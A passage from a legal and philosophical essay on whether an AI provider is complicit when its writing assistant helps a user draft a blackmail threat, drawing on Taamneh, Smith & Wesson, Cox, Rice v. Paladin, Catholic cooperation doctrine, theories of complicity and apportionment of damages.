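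In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court treated this framework as a distillation of older common-law principles, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023). An ISIS supporter had attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul in 2017, and the family of Nawras Alassaf, who died there, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their services and had done too little to stop it. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (quoted in Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, 2023).

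The last column of the table applies the same factors to an assistant that writes the threat to Hale.

| Factor | Hamilton's help to Welch | The platforms in *Taamneh* | An assistant that writes the threat to Hale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the wrong | Burglaries for profit, one ending in a killing | A terrorist attack | Blackmail by message, which depends on its wording |
| Amount of help | Letters, inventories and accounts for the stolen goods | Ordinary accounts and automatic recommendations | The text of the threat |
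| Presence when it happened | Absent | Absent | Absent when the user sends it |
| Relation to the wrongdoer | Lived with him and shared the proceeds | Arm's length, as with a billion other users | One customer among millions |
| State of mind | Knew he was doing something illegal | Knew that ISIS supporters used the services | The user stated the plan, but no employee read it |
| Duration | About five years | Several years of general service | Perhaps a minute |

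The Court treated the amount of help and the degree of knowledge as partial substitutes, so a defendant who gives direct and important help can be liable on weaker proof of a guilty mind than one whose help is remote. In *Taamneh* the plaintiffs' case was weak on both, because ISIS had used standard features and nobody had connected those features to the nightclub attack. Henderson and colleagues point out that the Court left room for a different result if a platform had consciously chosen to promote a particular terrorist group's content.

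Writing the threat is much closer to the wrong than hosting a recruitment video is. The words themselves frighten Hale, and the assistant wrote them after the user had named the victim and the sum. The provider's position is therefore weakest on how much help it gave, and its best defence is that no employee knew. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reads *Taamneh* as a decision about passive delivery that left open what happens when a platform uses AI to recharacterise its users' content. The firm discusses the case as part of Section 230 law, although the Court decided it on aiding and abetting, but it is right that the question remains open. The platforms' algorithms treated ISIS videos like any other videos, whereas a writing assistant's reply depends on what the user wants to do.

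### Services offered alike to everyone

Mexico sued seven American gun companies, arguing that they had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over the criminal use of their products, so Mexico had to show that the companies had taken part in a violation of the law. In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not shown this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which adopts Hand's language about taking part in something one wishes to bring about.

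Kagan drew three principles from earlier cases. Aiding usually means helping with a specific wrong, so a plaintiff who alleges help with a whole category of wrongs must show that the help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Aiding also usually requires an act rather than a failure to act. Finally, routine business that occasionally helps a criminal is unlikely to count, even if the merchant knows some customers will misuse the goods. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the manufacturers assisted. The manufacturers sold through independent distributors and treated rogue dealers the same as honest ones.

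She contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy supplied morphine to a small-town doctor, John Tate. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which came to at least 300 times as much morphine a year. The company offered him special discounts on his largest orders and kept selling after the Bureau of Narcotics warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

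A provider would say that its assistant is on Smith & Wesson's side of this line, because everyone gets the same model on the same terms, and a blackmailer gets a tailored reply only because every user does. But a solicitor can't excuse writing a blackmail letter by pointing out that she drafts letters for anyone who walks in. Equal terms do not make the help general when the service consists of writing something for the customer's stated purpose. The solicitor would be guilty because she had read the instructions, however, and that fact is in dispute with an assistant.

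The Supreme Court considered general services again in March 2026, in the copyright case *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). According to the opinion, music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, 163,148 notices of illegal file-sharing in roughly two years. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it ended only 32 subscriptions for infringement. Over the same period, it cut off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

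The Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe, and that knowing a customer will infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service had no substantial lawful use.

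Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the rule. Under it, she wrote, a company could without liability sell a connection to a customer who explained that his previous provider had cut him off for years of piracy. She would have applied ordinary aiding and abetting law, which sometimes treats a person who acts while substantially certain of a result as having intended it. Cox would still have won, because a notice identified only the connection, which anyone in the house or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password might have used to infringe.

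Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. The maker of a video recorder has no contact with the buyer after the sale, but a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and may learn what a particular customer intends. His criticism is even more persuasive for assistants than for internet access, because Cox had to infer its customers' plans from outside complaints, whereas the user in the Hale example typed the plan into the service.

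*Cox* is binding only in copyright, and the majority did not say how its rule relates to aiding and abetting elsewhere. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects lawsuits over infringement by users of generative AI to be harder to win. It is no longer enough that a company had reason to know of its users' infringement, which Judge Stein partly relied on in the case against OpenAI. But the ruling protects companies only from liability for what their users do. If a model supplies the next paragraph of a newspaper article word for word, the newspaper can still argue that the company itself copied it.

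### Words as assistance

People can aid a crime with words alone, as a lookout does by shouting a warning. American courts have been more reluctant to apply this to books, because the First Amendment protects most published speech, including speech in favour of breaking the law.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the best-known exception. Paladin had published a manual for contract killers. A man who had bought it murdered three people in Maryland in 1993, and the victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting him. Paladin argued that the First Amendment protected it whatever its motives. To get a ruling on that point, it agreed, for the purposes of its motion, that it had marketed the book partly to criminals, that it had intended some buyers to use it to plan murders, and that it had assisted this murderer.

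Paladin's concessions were a mistake, because the federal appeals court held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher that acts with the specific purpose of helping people commit murder. Speakers may argue in the abstract that a crime is justified, but the court considered the manual too detailed and practical to be that kind of advocacy. The judges also thought a jury might have inferred Paladin's intent from the book and the way Paladin sold it, even without the concessions. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial.

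Courts have seldom followed *Rice*, mainly because other publishers don't admit, as Paladin did, that they wanted murders to happen. The court said Paladin made its admission "in almost taunting defiance" and expected few similar cases. Henderson and colleagues note that scholars have heavily criticised the reasoning and that most courts faced with less extreme facts have refused to impose liability. Several of the decisions they cite, over a television drama, a magazine article and a rock song, came before *Rice*, so *Rice* departed from an established pattern. A novelist or a curious reader can buy the same book as a murderer, and a court that held publishers liable for every criminal reader would keep the book from the other readers too.

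That concern is weaker when the speaker is helping one person with one document. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), a tax protester had given seminars telling people how to avoid income tax and had helped some of them with false returns. The Ninth Circuit reversed most of his convictions because the trial judge had not told the jury that the First Amendment might protect what he said at the seminars. It upheld the convictions for returns he had helped prepare.

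An assistant does both kinds of work. If a user asks how blackmailers usually put pressure on their victims, the answer resembles a seminar or a book, and a crime novelist might want it as much as a criminal would. Writing the message to Hale resembles filling in the false return, and no other reader would lose anything if the assistant declined. The distinction between general information and a contribution to a particular wrongful document is therefore more useful for assistants than *Rice*, and it doesn't depend on a provider conceding its intent.

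It does depend on the user having disclosed the plan. A user who says the message is for a short story may be lying, but a human ghostwriter who believed the lie would not be an accomplice.

### Whose intent counts

If the user sends the threat and Hale pays, the user is guilty of blackmail. The provider's guilt depends on whether anyone's state of mind can count as the company's. Courts treat what a company's people know and intend as the company's own knowledge and intent. Since 1909, US federal courts have allowed juries to convict a corporation of a crime that an employee committed at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court went further and let a jury add together what several employees knew, so that a bank could not avoid conviction by dividing a task among them.

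Neither rule applies to the exchange about Hale. No employee wrote the threat, and none knew of the user's plan, so there is no knowledge to combine. Henderson and colleagues concluded in 2023 that liability for aiding a crime was unlikely in all but the most extreme AI cases, since even a general awareness that a model sometimes gives criminals useful advice would probably not be enough. *Smith & Wesson* and *Cox* have since strengthened that conclusion.

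A person at the company could still acquire the necessary state of mind. Many providers use software to flag suspicious conversations for staff to review. If a reviewer reads the user's plan and leaves the account open, and the user returns the next day for help with a second threat, the company is in much the same position as the pharmacy after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it. Unlike in Mexico's case, the principal and the crime would be identified.

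Intent might also come from how a company trains its model. Henderson and colleagues imagine a firm that tells the employees who rate a model's answers to reward it for *always* being helpful, with no exception for crimes. An employee who followed that instruction would knowingly make the model better at carrying out criminal requests. The researchers expect this to be rare in an ordinary company and more plausible for someone who adapts a model for a harmful purpose. The simplest case would be a tool advertised to blackmailers, since the advertising would prove its maker's intent.

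Deliberate ignorance can also take the place of knowledge in some areas of law. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court said that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A company that leaves millions of private conversations unread doesn't meet that test, because it can have good reasons for not reading them. It might meet the test if it switched off a working detector because the detector kept finding blackmailers.

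The most ambitious argument is that a court should attribute the model's own processing to the company, as Judge Seeborg came close to doing with Meta's automated review in *Bouck*. Even a court that did so to find knowledge would have difficulty finding purpose. Hale's lawyer could say that the provider built a system to carry out users' wishes and that it carried out this one. The provider would reply that it had also trained the system to refuse such requests, and that writing the threat was a failure of that training. This is a good reply, because an organisation that tries to prevent something and fails has usually been careless at worst. In *Cox*, the majority counted the company's warnings and suspensions as evidence against intent, even though they had led to few terminations.

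This gives providers a better incentive than the *Prodigy* ruling did, because training a model to refuse blackmail makes it harder to prove that the company meant to help blackmailers. But it also gives them a reason not to have staff review conversations, because a reviewer who reads a plan and does nothing may give the company the specific knowledge it otherwise lacked. A provider can remove that risk by acting on what its reviewers find.

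A company can therefore sell a service that writes a blackmail message on request and owe nothing as an accomplice if nobody there read the request. Henderson and colleagues find the state-of-mind requirements troubling for a similar reason and would abandon them for defamation by AI, though they would not go as far as strict liability. Abandoning them makes less sense for aiding and abetting, because that doctrine exists to single out helpers who share in the guilt of a wrong. A company that carelessly failed to block a request has done something different, which negligence law already covers.

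### Florida's attempt to hold OpenAI criminally responsible

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone furthest towards treating an AI company as a criminal accomplice. Rohrer (2026) reported on September 29, in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, that Uthmeier had filed again in his June lawsuit against OpenAI. Rohrer described the criminal side of Uthmeier's investigation as an inquiry into possible charges.

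Intent would be an immediate problem for a prosecution. Florida treats a person who aids a crime as a principal, but jurors must find that the helper consciously intended the crime to be committed. Prosecutors would have to show that an OpenAI employee had that intent, or offer a new theory about whose intent counts. OpenAI could also try to use Section 230, which overrides inconsistent state laws but does not limit federal criminal law. That defence would be stronger for the user's words than for anything ChatGPT wrote in reply.

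Uthmeier wants new penalties for corporations whose chatbots "engage in crimes", according to *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026). A statute written that way could let prosecutors convict a company without finding a guilty employee, by treating the chatbot's output as the company's criminal act. Legislators would still have to decide what the company must have known. If they required no knowledge, the statute would resemble the Los Angeles ordinance under which Eleazer Smith was jailed over a book he hadn't read, and OpenAI would have a serious argument that it was unconstitutional.

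## The ethics of helping with someone else's wrong

A person who helps with a wrong can deserve blame even if no court would hold them liable. Catholic moral theologians worked out detailed rules about such help because priests had to advise servants, shopkeepers and printers whose ordinary work sometimes helped other people sin. Modern philosophers who write about complicity disagree about whether the helper's aim or the effect of the help matters more.

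### Sharing the wrongdoer's aim

The eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori distinguished formal from material cooperation in another person's wrong. Formal cooperation "concurs in the bad will of the other" and is always sinful, while material cooperation contributes only to the other person's bad action (translated by the Catholic theologian Germain Grisez in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*). Liguori allowed material cooperation if the helper's own act was acceptable in itself and the helper had a good enough reason, given how serious the wrong was and how closely the help was connected with it.

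On Grisez's reading, cooperation is formal when the helper intends something bad that the wrongdoer also intends, even if their motives differ. In one of his examples, Tony tells a gang leader when flammable goods will reach a rival's warehouse. The leader wants revenge and Tony enjoys watching large fires, but both intend the warehouse to burn. Cooperation can be formal even if the helper hates the wrong. Christine, a manager, wants nothing to do with prostitution, but she arranges for an escort agency to serve a client because she needs the client's contract. Grisez counts this as formal cooperation because she intends the agency to do its part.

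A ghostwriter who is disgusted by blackmail but agrees to make the message to Hale scarier is in Christine's position. She can't do this well without aiming to frighten him, whereas someone who corrects the message's spelling has to aim only at correct spelling. It is therefore much harder to avoid sharing the writer's aim when composing the next part of a wrongful text than when polishing it.

Some helpers deny sharing the wrongdoer's aim. The American bishops' directives for Catholic hospitals, explained for staff in *The Principle of Cooperation* (Keenan and Kopfensteiner, 1995), address this with the idea of implicit formal cooperation. Such a helper still cooperates formally if nothing else could explain the help. A ghostwriter who says she was only practising her prose would struggle to pass this test if the client had named the victim and the sum.

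Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, disputes the reading that formal cooperation depends entirely on shared intention. He points out that Liguori discussed earlier definitions of that kind and then preferred to call cooperation formal when it *contributes to* the other person's bad will. The difference matters when a user is still hesitating. If a helper tells the user that the threat is justified and that Hale deserves it, this strengthens the user's bad intention, whatever the helper wants. An assistant that expresses approval of a user's grudge while correcting the grammar might do the same.

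### Typesetters, proofreaders and sellers of ink

Liguori's followers turned his distinction into practical rulings. *Sin, Cooperation in*, an encyclopedia article, grades help by how close it is to the wrong. It calls an anaesthetist's help with a sinful operation proximate and the help of the nurse who prepares the instruments remote. Heribert Jone, a Capuchin friar, applied the same idea to publishing in *Moral Theology*, a manual whose preface dates from 1953, where he ranked the jobs involved in producing books and papers hostile to faith or morals.

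| Work on the harmful publication | Reason the worker needs, according to Jone |
|---|---|
| Printing, publishing or editing it | No reason is good enough |
| Typesetting or proofreading it | An extremely serious one, such as having no other way to earn a living |
| Preparing paper, mixing ink or servicing the presses | A moderately serious one, and only for a time |
| Selling ink, paper or machinery to the printer | Ordinary profit |

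Proofreading ranks surprisingly high on this list, given that American judges treat spelling corrections as harmless under Section 230 and the proofreader, like the mechanic, adds no ideas to the book. But Jone was writing about people who knew the publication was harmful and helped get it into print by working on its words. An assistant that corrects "theif" in the original accusation doesn't know whether the accusation is false. If the user has announced a plan to blackmail Hale, correcting the message's spelling looks much more like the proofreading Jone described.

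Jone also came close to distinguishing transformation from extension. He allowed office workers to copy accounts that would injure other people if their employer ordered them to, but they needed very good reasons to draft such statements themselves.

The excuses Jone accepts mostly concern hardship. A typesetter may have a family to feed, and a taxi driver who refuses disreputable passengers loses income. An assistant has no wages to lose, and a large provider can afford to lose a blackmailer's subscription. Anyone who uses Jone's rules to defend an assistant's help has to rely on the good it does for users instead.

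Grisez found a more general weakness in the tradition. Liguori required a reason proportionate to the gravity of the wrong and the closeness of the help, but he didn't explain how to weigh that reason against them. He also left out many side effects, including those on the helper's character, the relationship with the wrongdoer and third parties. Grisez adds in *Living a Christian Life* that people who help reluctantly at first often come to hope the project succeeds, especially when the wrongdoer is a friend.

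### Three modern accounts of complicity

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, however little difference each makes. One of his main examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind, but every crew meant to do its share.

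On this account, polishing a text can make someone complicit. A friend who corrects the spelling in the blackmail message as her part of the plan is accountable for the blackmail, even though Hale would have understood the threat without her corrections. Someone who writes the next two paragraphs without knowing about the plan has not joined it, however much the paragraphs help. A paid translator who knows about the plan but doesn't care whether Hale pays is a harder case, because it is unclear whether she is taking part in the blackmail or only doing her job.

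John Gardner, another legal philosopher, thought that accomplices are responsible because they help to cause the wrong, and that they differ from the main wrongdoer in doing so through another person's choice. The obvious objection is that some helpers seem to cause nothing. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry published on Gardner's website, gives the example of someone who sells a gun to a killer who could easily have found another, so the victim would have died anyway. Gardner answered by describing the outcome more precisely, as a killing with *this* gun, to which the seller did contribute.

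By the same reasoning, even someone who only corrects the spelling is a cause of the message that Hale actually received. This seems too broad, because correct spelling adds nothing to his fear. The person who wrote the frightening paragraph did contribute to it. We can therefore use Gardner's account to distinguish the two helpers only if we also ask which features of the text caused the harm.

Kutz and Gardner disagree most clearly about help that fails. Suppose a ghostwriter joins the blackmail plan and writes a paragraph, but the user deletes it and sends only their own words. Kutz could still hold the ghostwriter accountable for the blackmail because she took part in it. Gardner would have to find some other effect she had, such as encouraging the user. If there was none, then for Gardner she tried to help and failed. That may reflect just as badly on her character, but she didn't contribute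 to what happened to Hale.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They consider it worse when the main wrong is more serious and when the helper acts more freely and knows more about the wrong. It also depends on how large and central the helper's contribution was, how close it came to the wrong, and whether the helper could still undo that contribution. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes complicity worse, but in their account a knowing contribution can be enough without it.

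When a user has disclosed the blackmail plan, the two kinds of help involve an equally serious wrong and equal knowledge on the helper's part. They differ in how much they contribute, since the threat's effect depends on its wording. This comparison fits ordinary judgments better than a rule that makes one helper an accomplice and the other innocent. But Lepora and Goodin don't say exactly how much weight each factor has, so their account has some of the vagueness that Grisez complained of in Liguori's.

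They also argue that complicity can be the right choice overall. A doctor who treats a torture victim may allow the torture to continue, but the victim may want and need the treatment. A translator might likewise translate a blackmail message so that Hale, the victim, can take it to the police, even though the words are the same as in the blackmailer's version.

### "They could get it elsewhere"

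Helpers often defend themselves by saying that someone else would have done the work. Jonathan Glover examined this defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist offered a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did the research, but he knows that another scientist will take the job if he refuses. Glover observed that the same argument would excuse a hired killer, since somebody else can always be found to do that work too.

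The defence combines two claims, that the help adds little or no harm and that the helper therefore deserves no blame. The first can be true even if the second is false.

Whether the help adds harm depends on a comparison:

added harm = harm if the helper agrees − harm if the helper refuses

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, makes the same comparison for good deeds. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. If a harmful message does an average harm H, and a refused user has a probability q of getting an equally effective message elsewhere, then helping adds (1 − q) × H of harm on average.

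Suppose 1,000 users ask an assistant for blackmail messages, each message would do £5,000 of harm, and 90 percent of the users would find help elsewhere if refused. Refusing them all would still prevent 100 messages and £500,000 of harm. A provider sets its policy for all 1,000 users at once, so the likelihood that they would find help elsewhere is a weaker excuse for the provider than for a ghostwriter deciding whether to help one client. Refusing can also increase the total harm, because a refused user may turn to a tool that writes a more effective threat.

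For some requests, q is close to 1. Any word processor can correct "theif", so refusing protects Hale very little. OpenAI gives some weight to low added risk in its rules for a similar reason.

Small contributions raise a separate problem, which Glover illustrated with a story about bandits. A hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so every villager goes hungry again, but each bandit can say that nobody noticed losing the one bean he took. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) points out that pollution usually works this way.

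Fake reviews can work like this too. If a hundred people each ask an assistant to polish one invented complaint about a restaurant, no single review may drive away a noticeable number of customers, but together they could close it. Kutz's account applies more easily if the reviewers follow a shared plan than if they have never heard of each other. The theologian Albino Barrera builds on Kutz to explain responsibility for harms that markets cause without anyone planning them, while Dominic Farrell defends the older principle of cooperation against his criticisms. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

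The bean argument doesn't settle the scientist's case, because his replacement would do the same harm. Glover looked instead for side effects. The scientist could do more useful research elsewhere, his refusal might make weapons work less respectable among his colleagues, and a job he despises might damage his character. Glover thought these reasons were usually strong but could fail, for example when the scientist is obscure, has a large family and has no other job offers. A major AI provider isn't obscure, and competitors and regulators notice what it refuses.

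Glover also considered a principle he took from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: lies may come into the world, but not through me. He was sceptical of it. In an example by Bernard Williams, a traveller can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and soldiers will shoot all twenty if he declines. Glover suspected that someone who refused in order to keep his own conscience clear would be making other people suffer for it. He argued that we can admire such a person's character and still think the decision wrong.

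That criticism is weak when a user wants help with blackmail, because nobody dies if the assistant refuses and Hale may be better off. It is more convincing when a refusal hurts an innocent person. For example, a provider that refused to translate any threatening message would fail people who receive threats in a language they can't read.

The claim about blame fails more often than the claim about harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts hold a person liable for causing a harm that someone else was about to cause anyway, and they do not hold the second person liable. Two people who independently start fires that merge and destroy a house are also both liable, although either fire would have been enough. If people were excused whenever someone else would have caused the same harm, both arsonists would be excused and nobody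 would be responsible for destroying the house.

Jone gave availability a more limited role. An owner who rents out a hall for an immoral show needs a very serious reason if refusing would prevent the show, and still needs a reason, though a less serious one, if other halls are easy to find. MacAskill defends taking certain morally controversial jobs partly on the ground that someone else would fill them, but he doesn't extend his conclusion to hit men or child traffickers.

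The request for supporting details about Hale shows that one of the two claims can be true without the other. An assistant that invents a theft in March may add almost no harm, because the user could invent one in ten seconds. But a friend who supplied that detail would still have made up evidence against a man who might be innocent.

### Whose words are they?

The sociologist Erving Goffman showed in his essay *Footing* (1979) that "speaker" can mean several things. The animator voices the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose position they state. These roles often belong to one person, but they don't have to. When a press secretary reads out a statement that a speechwriter drafted for a president, each has a different role. (Goffman's "principal" has nothing to do with the criminal lawyer's principal, who commits the crime.)

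If the user sends the longer message about Hale, the user is speaking and the message expresses the user's position. But the user wrote three of its sentences and the assistant wrote the rest. Correcting the spelling hardly changes who wrote the message. Translating it into Spanish changes more, because the assistant chooses every word, even though it adds no claim of its own.

Goffman's distinction helps in assessing Stanger and Schneier's proposal to excuse companies when a human adopts the output. A user who signs the message adopts its position and becomes answerable for asserting it. But signing doesn't change who made up the theft in March. A speechwriter who invents a statistic has done something wrong even if the president gladly reads it out, though the president should also have checked it.

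Adopting a text also means less if the user didn't understand it. Someone who sends a translation they can't read may have been careless, but if the translation wrongly made their accusation stronger, the stronger accusation was never their position.

Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues described an imbalance between praise and blame in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023). It arises because credit normally depends on skill and effort, and a user who typed a short prompt may have shown neither, while blame doesn't require any skill. A user who sends forty colleagues an unchecked accusation has been reckless even if the assistant wrote all of it.

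Some of the same researchers later surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about users who had produced beneficial or harmful text (Brian Earp and colleagues, *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, 2024). The users had worked without AI, with a standard model, or with a model trained on their own earlier writing. Participants generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for good results than users of the standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful text, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people who used either model more than people who had used none.

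These results fit the idea that credit depends on personal contribution in a way that blame doesn't. They also count against the assumption that users look less guilty when an assistant writes the harmful part. The questions were about users, so the results don't show how much blame the provider deserves, and public opinion might also be mistaken.

### What the user stands to lose

Rules about complicity focus on the helper and the victim, and can leave out the person asking for help. T. M. Scanlon's *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979) separates the interests of speakers, people who want to hear them, and bystanders who bear the costs. A user who has really been robbed has a strong interest in saying so clearly. The manager has an interest in receiving a complaint that makes sense, and Hale has an interest in not being falsely accused.

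Refusals burden some users more than others. A confident writer who can't get help will write the complaint alone, while someone who struggles with spelling or works in a second language may give up. This is a good reason for an assistant to proofread and translate accusations it can't verify. It is a much weaker reason to invent evidence, which was never part of the user's own account.

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), John Searle argued that a novelist only pretends to assert things, without meaning to deceive. In Goffman's terms, a novelist who writes a murderer's confession composes the words but doesn't hold the position they express. Helping with the confession is helping with a novel, and a helper who refused to write villains would be useless to most novelists.

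But text that only pretends to assert something can still do harm. If a story includes accurate instructions for making a poison, a reader could follow them. A blackmail letter to an invented character about an invented secret is useful only in the story, but one that gives Martin Hale's name, his workplace and a deadline for paying £500 could be copied straight into an email. A novelist would lose little if the assistant changed those details.

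The user may be lying about the novel. Jone discussed a similar problem for booksellers, who could sell certain books only to customers with the Church's permission to read them. He allowed a bookseller who was in doubt to presume that the customer had permission, on the maxim that nobody counts as bad until proved so. The same presumption is a reasonable starting point for fiction, until the user says what the message is really for.

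### The assistant and its makers

So far the helper has often been an imaginary friend or ghostwriter, because people disagree about whether a machine can be complicit at all. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that software can do good or evil, and be accountable for it, without having a mind or being responsible as a person is. Deborah Johnson replied in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) that computer systems matter morally but have no intentions of their own, because what they do derives from the people who design and use them.

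The accounts of complicity mostly support Johnson's conclusion here. Kutz requires an intention to take part, and Lepora and Goodin require responsibility for the contribution. A model's output can respond closely to a stated plan, but that does not settle whether the model intends anything. Gardner emphasises causes, and the assistant plainly helped to cause the message, but that does not distinguish it from the keyboard.

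*Causation in the Law* notes that lawyers treat harm done through a machine as direct, so killing someone with a spring-gun, a trap that fires when the victim disturbs it, is as direct as pulling a trigger. A contribution is indirect only when another person's choice comes between it and the harm. If the assistant is a mechanism, a user who has it write a threat causes the harm as directly as if they had written the threat by hand. The provider's contribution is indirect, because the user freely chose to send the message.

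Someone who contributes indirectly to a wrong can still be blameworthy. The entry gives the example of a man who hires a killer, where neither person's responsibility for the death reduces the other's. The user's guilt is therefore no reason to excuse the provider. Even if some future assistant could itself be blamed, its makers would still be responsible for what they had done.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that it is unfair to blame the makers of a machine that learns for its behaviour, because they can't fully predict or control it. This is persuasive for an output that nobody could have anticipated, but much less so for blackmail, because a provider can expect some users to ask for threats and can test how the model responds.

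The makers' choice also differs from a ghostwriter's. They decided how the assistant should respond to people who announce plans like this user's, but nobody at the company decided to help this user frighten Hale. Its staff therefore didn't share the user's aim, and on Kutz's account they probably took no part in the plan. If a safeguard fails despite their care, that is a mistake. But if they knew that the assistant regularly wrote blackmail messages and did nothing because refusals lost subscribers, they would be knowingly contributing to blackmail, even without having heard of any victim.

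## Dividing damages between the user, the company and the victim

The user and the provider can each deserve full blame for the same message, but Hale can recover his loss only once, and he bears any part that neither of them pays. American states have different rules for dividing fault, and the duty to pay damages, among several parties (apportionment). The rule that applies can matter more to Hale than the percentages of fault a jury chooses.

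### One loss of $100,000

Suppose the assistant adds the theft in March to the user's message, and the user sends it without checking it. Hale loses his job and $100,000 in earnings. A jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the user for carelessly sending the message, 30 percent to the provider for careless design, and 10 percent to Hale for ignoring his manager's request for the fund's receipts. This example treats Hale's claim as ordinary negligence, in which juries often divide fault this way.

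Under comparative negligence, which most states use in some form, a court first deducts Hale's own 10 percent share of the fault, so he can recover up to $90,000. Many of these states also refuse all damages to a victim who bears about half the fault or more, but Hale is well below that. Under contributory negligence, which Maryland, North Carolina and a few other places still apply, a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

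The court then divides the $90,000 between the defendants. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, Hale can collect the full $90,000 from either of them, and whichever pays can try to recover the other's share. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a common compromise in which a defendant can be made to pay the others' shares only if it has at least 51 percent of the fault.

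Some courts and statutes instead divide an uncollectible share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), a California appeals court approved dividing a bankrupt party's share two to one between an injured driver who was 20 percent at fault and a defendant who was 10 percent at fault. In Hale's case, the provider would pay $45,000 of the user's unpaid $60,000, and Hale would lose the other $15,000.

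| Rule | Both defendants can pay | The user has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, proportionate liability | User $60,000, provider $30,000 | Provider pays $30,000, Hale bears $70,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | Hale collects $90,000 from either, and they settle up 60 to 30 | Provider pays $90,000, Hale bears $10,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint liability only from 51 percent | Hale can collect all $90,000 from the user, or $30,000 of it from the provider | Provider pays $30,000, Hale bears $70,000 |
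| Comparative negligence, unpaid share reallocated | User $60,000, provider $30,000 | Provider pays $75,000, Hale bears $25,000 |
| Contributory negligence | Nobody pays, Hale bears $100,000 | Nobody pays, Hale bears $100,000 |

The last column is the more realistic one, since few people who send reckless emails could pay $60,000. Someone else then has to bear the user's share, and the provider was three times as much at fault as Hale, which is a good argument for joint and several liability. The argument against it is that a defendant can pay far more than its fault seems to justify. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a defendant with 1 percent of the fault has to pay $99,000. The rule also triples the provider's potential loss in Hale's case, which makes refusing accusations more attractive, as it did for Joyce's printers.

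In California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, defendants in injury and death cases are jointly liable for economic losses such as lost wages, but liable only for their own share of pain and distress. Voters set this rule in 1986 by passing Proposition 51. Suppose an injury caused $40,000 in lost wages and $60,000 in distress, the victim was 10 percent at fault, and the user had no money. A provider with 30 percent of the fault would owe $36,000 for the wages, which is everything except the victim's share, and $18,000 for the distress.

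### What terms of use can shift

Providers move some of this cost to users through their terms of use. The terms may make the user responsible for checking the output, limit what the provider owes the user, or require an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse the provider if somebody else sues it. With an indemnity, a provider that had paid Hale $90,000 could try to recover all of it from the user rather than just the user's $60,000 share. But when a provider has to pay the whole sum, it is usually because the user can't pay, and in that case the indemnity is worthless.

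Hale never agreed to the provider's terms, so they can't directly reduce his claim, but they may still affect how much he recovers. If the provider told users to check every factual claim, a jury might shift 10 percentage points of fault from the provider to the user. Under proportionate liability, Hale would then lose $10,000 if the user had no money.

A provider's terms of service protect it more when the user is the person harmed, because the user agreed to them. Even then, courts don't enforce every limit on liability, especially when the injury is physical or the user is a child.

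### What mock jurors did with the machine's share

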